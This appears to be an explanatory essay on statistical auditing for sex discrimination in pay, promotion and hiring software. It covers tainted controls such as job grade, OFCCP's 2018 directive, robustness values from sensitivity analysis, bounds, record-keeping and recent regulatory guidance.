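An auditor shouldn't accept a grade as a control merely because they find no statistically significant bias in it. Suppose a small firm promotes 16 of its 20 high-performing men and 12 of its 20 high-performing women. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in women's favour to 48 in men's. The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, and accept the grade only if the interval rules out a gap of that size.

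OFCCP, the US agency that sued Oracle, adopted part of this approach in its directive *Analysis of Contractor Compensation Practices During a Compliance Evaluation* (2018). The agency instructed staff to control for grade and performance ratings where they could, but also to test all variables for neutrality and omit any that discrimination had tainted. The directive listed job placement and access to preferred contracts or sales territories among the practices to examine. The law firm Orrick objected in *Change of Course?* that the directive gave no method for deciding whether a variable was tainted. One method would be to compare promotion rates among equally good employees.

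### A report for the two-grade firm

The auditor could report the results like this:

| Measure | Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap in pay | Women earn $6,000 less | The size of the gap, but not its cause |
| Within-grade gap, from a regression | Women earn about $870 more | Grade accounts for the gap arithmetically, but this doesn't clear the managers |
| Gap among high performers | Women earn $12,000 less | The firm pays women less than men who work equally well |
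| Women's rate of reaching grade 2 ÷ men's | 0.60 overall and among high performers | The gap arises in promotion, and performance doesn't explain it |

The within-grade figure doesn't show that the payroll office favours women. To test whether it does, the auditor would add a line that controls for both grade and performance, and that line would show no gap.

An employer may object that omitting grade compares unlike jobs, such as a junior programmer's and a department head's. This is a good objection if the auditor is testing the payroll office, so the table includes a within-grade line. It is much weaker if the auditor is testing the whole firm, since the 200 women do grade 1 work only because the managers didn't promote them.

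Even so, an auditor can't ignore real differences in work, as the ruling in *Oracle* showed. A description of the job is a better control than the grade label. OFCCP defined similar jobs by factors such as tasks, skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. If the managers also decided who got the demanding tasks, the auditor should audit those assignments too. The remedy for the 200 women is promotion and compensation for lost pay, rather than grade 2 pay for grade 1 work.

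### How strong would an unrecorded factor have to be?

A legitimate factor that nobody recorded could still explain the $12,000 gap. *Sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong such a factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

*Assessing Sensitivity to an Unobserved Binary Covariate in an Observational Study* (Rubin and Rosenbaum, 2012, reprinting a 1983 article) describes a way to test how much a single unrecorded yes-or-no factor could change a result. Jung and colleagues adapted the method to police frisks, where the factor might be a suspicious answer to an officer's question. The auditor chooses values for how common the factor is, how much it raises the chance of a frisk, and how much it raises the chance that a frisk finds a weapon. The auditor then adjusts the rest of the model to match the recorded data, recalculates the disparity, and repeats this for other plausible values.

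Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, offer a summary that doesn't require a yes-or-no factor. Let R² be the share of the variation in pay that sex explains after any controls, and let f² = R²/(1 − R²). The *robustness value* is

RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Among the two-grade firm's 1,000 high performers, sex explains 25% of the variation in pay. So f² is 0.25/0.75, or one-third, and

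RV = ½ × [√(1/9 + 4/3) − 1/3] ≈ 0.43

An unrecorded factor can't eliminate the gap if it explains less than 43% of the variation in sex and less than 43% of the variation in pay that sex leaves unexplained. A factor explains variation in sex to the extent that it predicts whether an employee is a man or a woman. A factor that explained 20% of each would reduce the gap from $12,000 to about $7,350.

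But a factor can fall short of 43% on one measure and exceed it on the other. Suppose grade 2 requires a certificate that all 500 high-performing men and 300 of the high-performing women hold. The certificate would explain only 25% of the variation in sex but all the remaining variation in pay, and controlling for it would eliminate the gap. The auditor should therefore ask the firm whether any such requirement exists and, if so, whether the work needs it and whether the managers decided who could train for it.

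There is no pass mark for a robustness value. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) does not propose one, because the judgment depends on which unrecorded factors are plausible. Auditors often compare the hypothetical factor with a recorded one such as experience, but this helps little if all the recorded factors are weak predictors. In *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett also warn that reusing the recorded factor's figures unchanged can understate the possible bias, and they provide software that calculates a proper limit on that bias.

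Outsiders can calculate a robustness value from an ordinary regression table, because they need only the estimate's t-value and degrees of freedom. Few researchers have done such checks. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at 64 non-experimental papers with a clear causal strategy, published in three leading political science journals in 2017, and found a formal sensitivity analysis in only four. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) extends robustness values to estimates of how much an intervention would reduce a disparity.

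These calculations test for missing controls but don't detect controls the auditor should have left out. If the two-grade firm drops its bonus, everyone in a grade earns the same, so the within-grade gap is zero and no unrecorded factor could change it. The result is perfectly robust to missing controls, even though the managers' decisions still cost women an average of $6,000 each.

### When to report a range

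A single number is misleading when the same records fit very different explanations. Firm A, whose managers marked women down, has the same records as Firm B, where women arrived with lower average quality. Suppose an auditor knows only that women's average quality on arrival was between 0 and 0.5 below men's. The firm could be paying women between $5,000 less and $2,000 more than equally good men, and the auditor should report the full range.

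Bounds are also better when the system decided who appears in the records, as with police stops, or when some people have no counterparts in the other group. *Sensitivity to Exogeneity Assumptions in Program Evaluation* explains that if a sensitivity analysis allows the unrecorded factor to be strong enough, the range of possible answers widens to the bounds that the economist Charles Manski derived in 1990. A range that includes zero is a reason to collect better evidence, and an employer shouldn't present it as proof of fairness.

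### Adding an experiment at one stage

An experiment can deal with unrecorded factors more directly, because the auditor controls what the decision-maker sees. At the two-grade firm, the auditor could have managers judge identical files under men's and women's names. If the managers favoured the men, a missing certificate couldn't explain the preference. If they treated both alike, the auditor would have to look harder for an unrecorded difference, or consider whether the managers behaved differently because they knew it was a test.

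Gaebler and colleagues cite two experiments with prosecutors. One varied the suspect's race, which allowed a direct comparison between races, but the cases were hypothetical and the decisions had no consequences for anyone. The other studied real charging decisions, where the researchers could hide race in the police narratives that prosecutors used but could not change it.

An auditor who runs an experiment still needs the firm's records. A test of the managers could show that they prefer men, but only the records show how many women missed promotion and how much pay they lost.

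### Which records to keep

An organization that makes decisions in several stages should keep at least these records for each case:

- *Rejected cases*: everyone who was eligible, including people whom a search or filter left out.
- *Intermediate scores*: every summary, score, rank and tier, with the time and the information behind it.
- *Overrides*: the software's recommendation, the final decision, who changed it, and why.
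- *Model versions*: the software version, instructions, settings, search terms and filters in use at the time.

Without version records, an auditor might pool decisions from before and after an update and report a rate that describes neither version. The auditor could also run a paired test on a newer model than the one that rejected the applicants.

Organizations should also keep records of the decisions people made before the software was adopted. Binkyte and colleagues propose comparing the total effect of a protected trait on past human decisions with its total effect on the software's predictions. If being a woman lowered the chance of selection by 10 percentage points when managers decided and lowers it by 6 with the software, the software has reduced the disparity but not removed it. The comparison could mislead if the applicants have also changed, so it is better to run the software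 on the old applications.

Galdón-Clavell found that Barcelona Activa kept no record of analysts' search keywords, their use of the age and sex filters, or their reasons for leaving candidates off a shortlist. Gender was missing from 24% of the agency's records.

Missing group data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose an employer interviews 80 of 400 men and 60 of 400 women, and also rejects 200 applicants whose sex it didn't record. Among applicants of known sex, women's interview rate is 0.75 times men's. The true ratio would be 0.50 if all 200 were women and about 1.13 if they were all men.

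### Does reporting several estimates invite cherry-picking?

The two-grade firm would probably quote the $870 from the report, and the women's lawyers would quote the $12,000, but each side can already hire an expert to produce the figure it prefers. The auditor can make selective quotation harder by stating in advance which question each estimate is for and publishing all the estimates in one table. Sharing the data also helps. When OFCCP notified a contractor of preliminary findings of discrimination, its directive required staff to attach the individual records needed to reproduce the regressions.

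Averaging the estimates would be a mistake. Researchers sometimes run every reasonable combination of controls and report the spread of results, which is called a *specification curve*. For the two-grade firm, the possible controls are grade and performance:

| Controls | Women's pay compared with men's |
|---|---|
| None | $6,000 less |
| Performance | $6,000 less |
| Grade | About $870 more |
| Grade and performance | The same |

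The median is $3,000 less, which doesn't answer any question an auditor would ask. A specification curve is more useful for choices that leave the question unchanged, such as whether to measure experience in years or in bands.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Recent guidance supports parts of this procedure. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), written for US judges, lists questions to ask about a regression, including how the expert defined the sample and whether an explanatory variable is *endogenous*. A variable can be endogenous when it shares an unrecorded cause with the outcome. A judge who asked these two questions could uncover many of the problems with grades and stop records.

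For hiring software, the National Law Review advises auditors to compare groups at each stage, including résumé scores, rankings, interviews, assessments and hires. This is close to auditing each score as an outcome. Galdón-Clavell's Barcelona audit is also a useful model for the first two steps because it lists the main risk and the missing information at each of the seven stages, although its salary bands were a poor control.

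The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report and draft guidance on automated recruitment decisions on 31 March 2026. It drew on evidence from more than 30 employers, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says that employers who involve people in these decisions should do so consistently for all candidates within a hiring stage. This consistency would help auditors, because if recruiters review only some candidates, the review becomes another system-generated variable. The report also urges employers to monitor better for bias, but it does not specify which controls they should use.

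The State Bar of California's *COAF Diversity Brief February 2026* (2026) says that the end of the EEOC's AI and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative in 2025 left employers without clear federal guidance on using AI responsibly. OFCCP's 2018 directive is more specific about tainted controls than the monitoring recommendations in any of these newer documents, but OFCCP wrote it to enforce Executive Order 11246, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Employers can still use the directive's method in their own audits.
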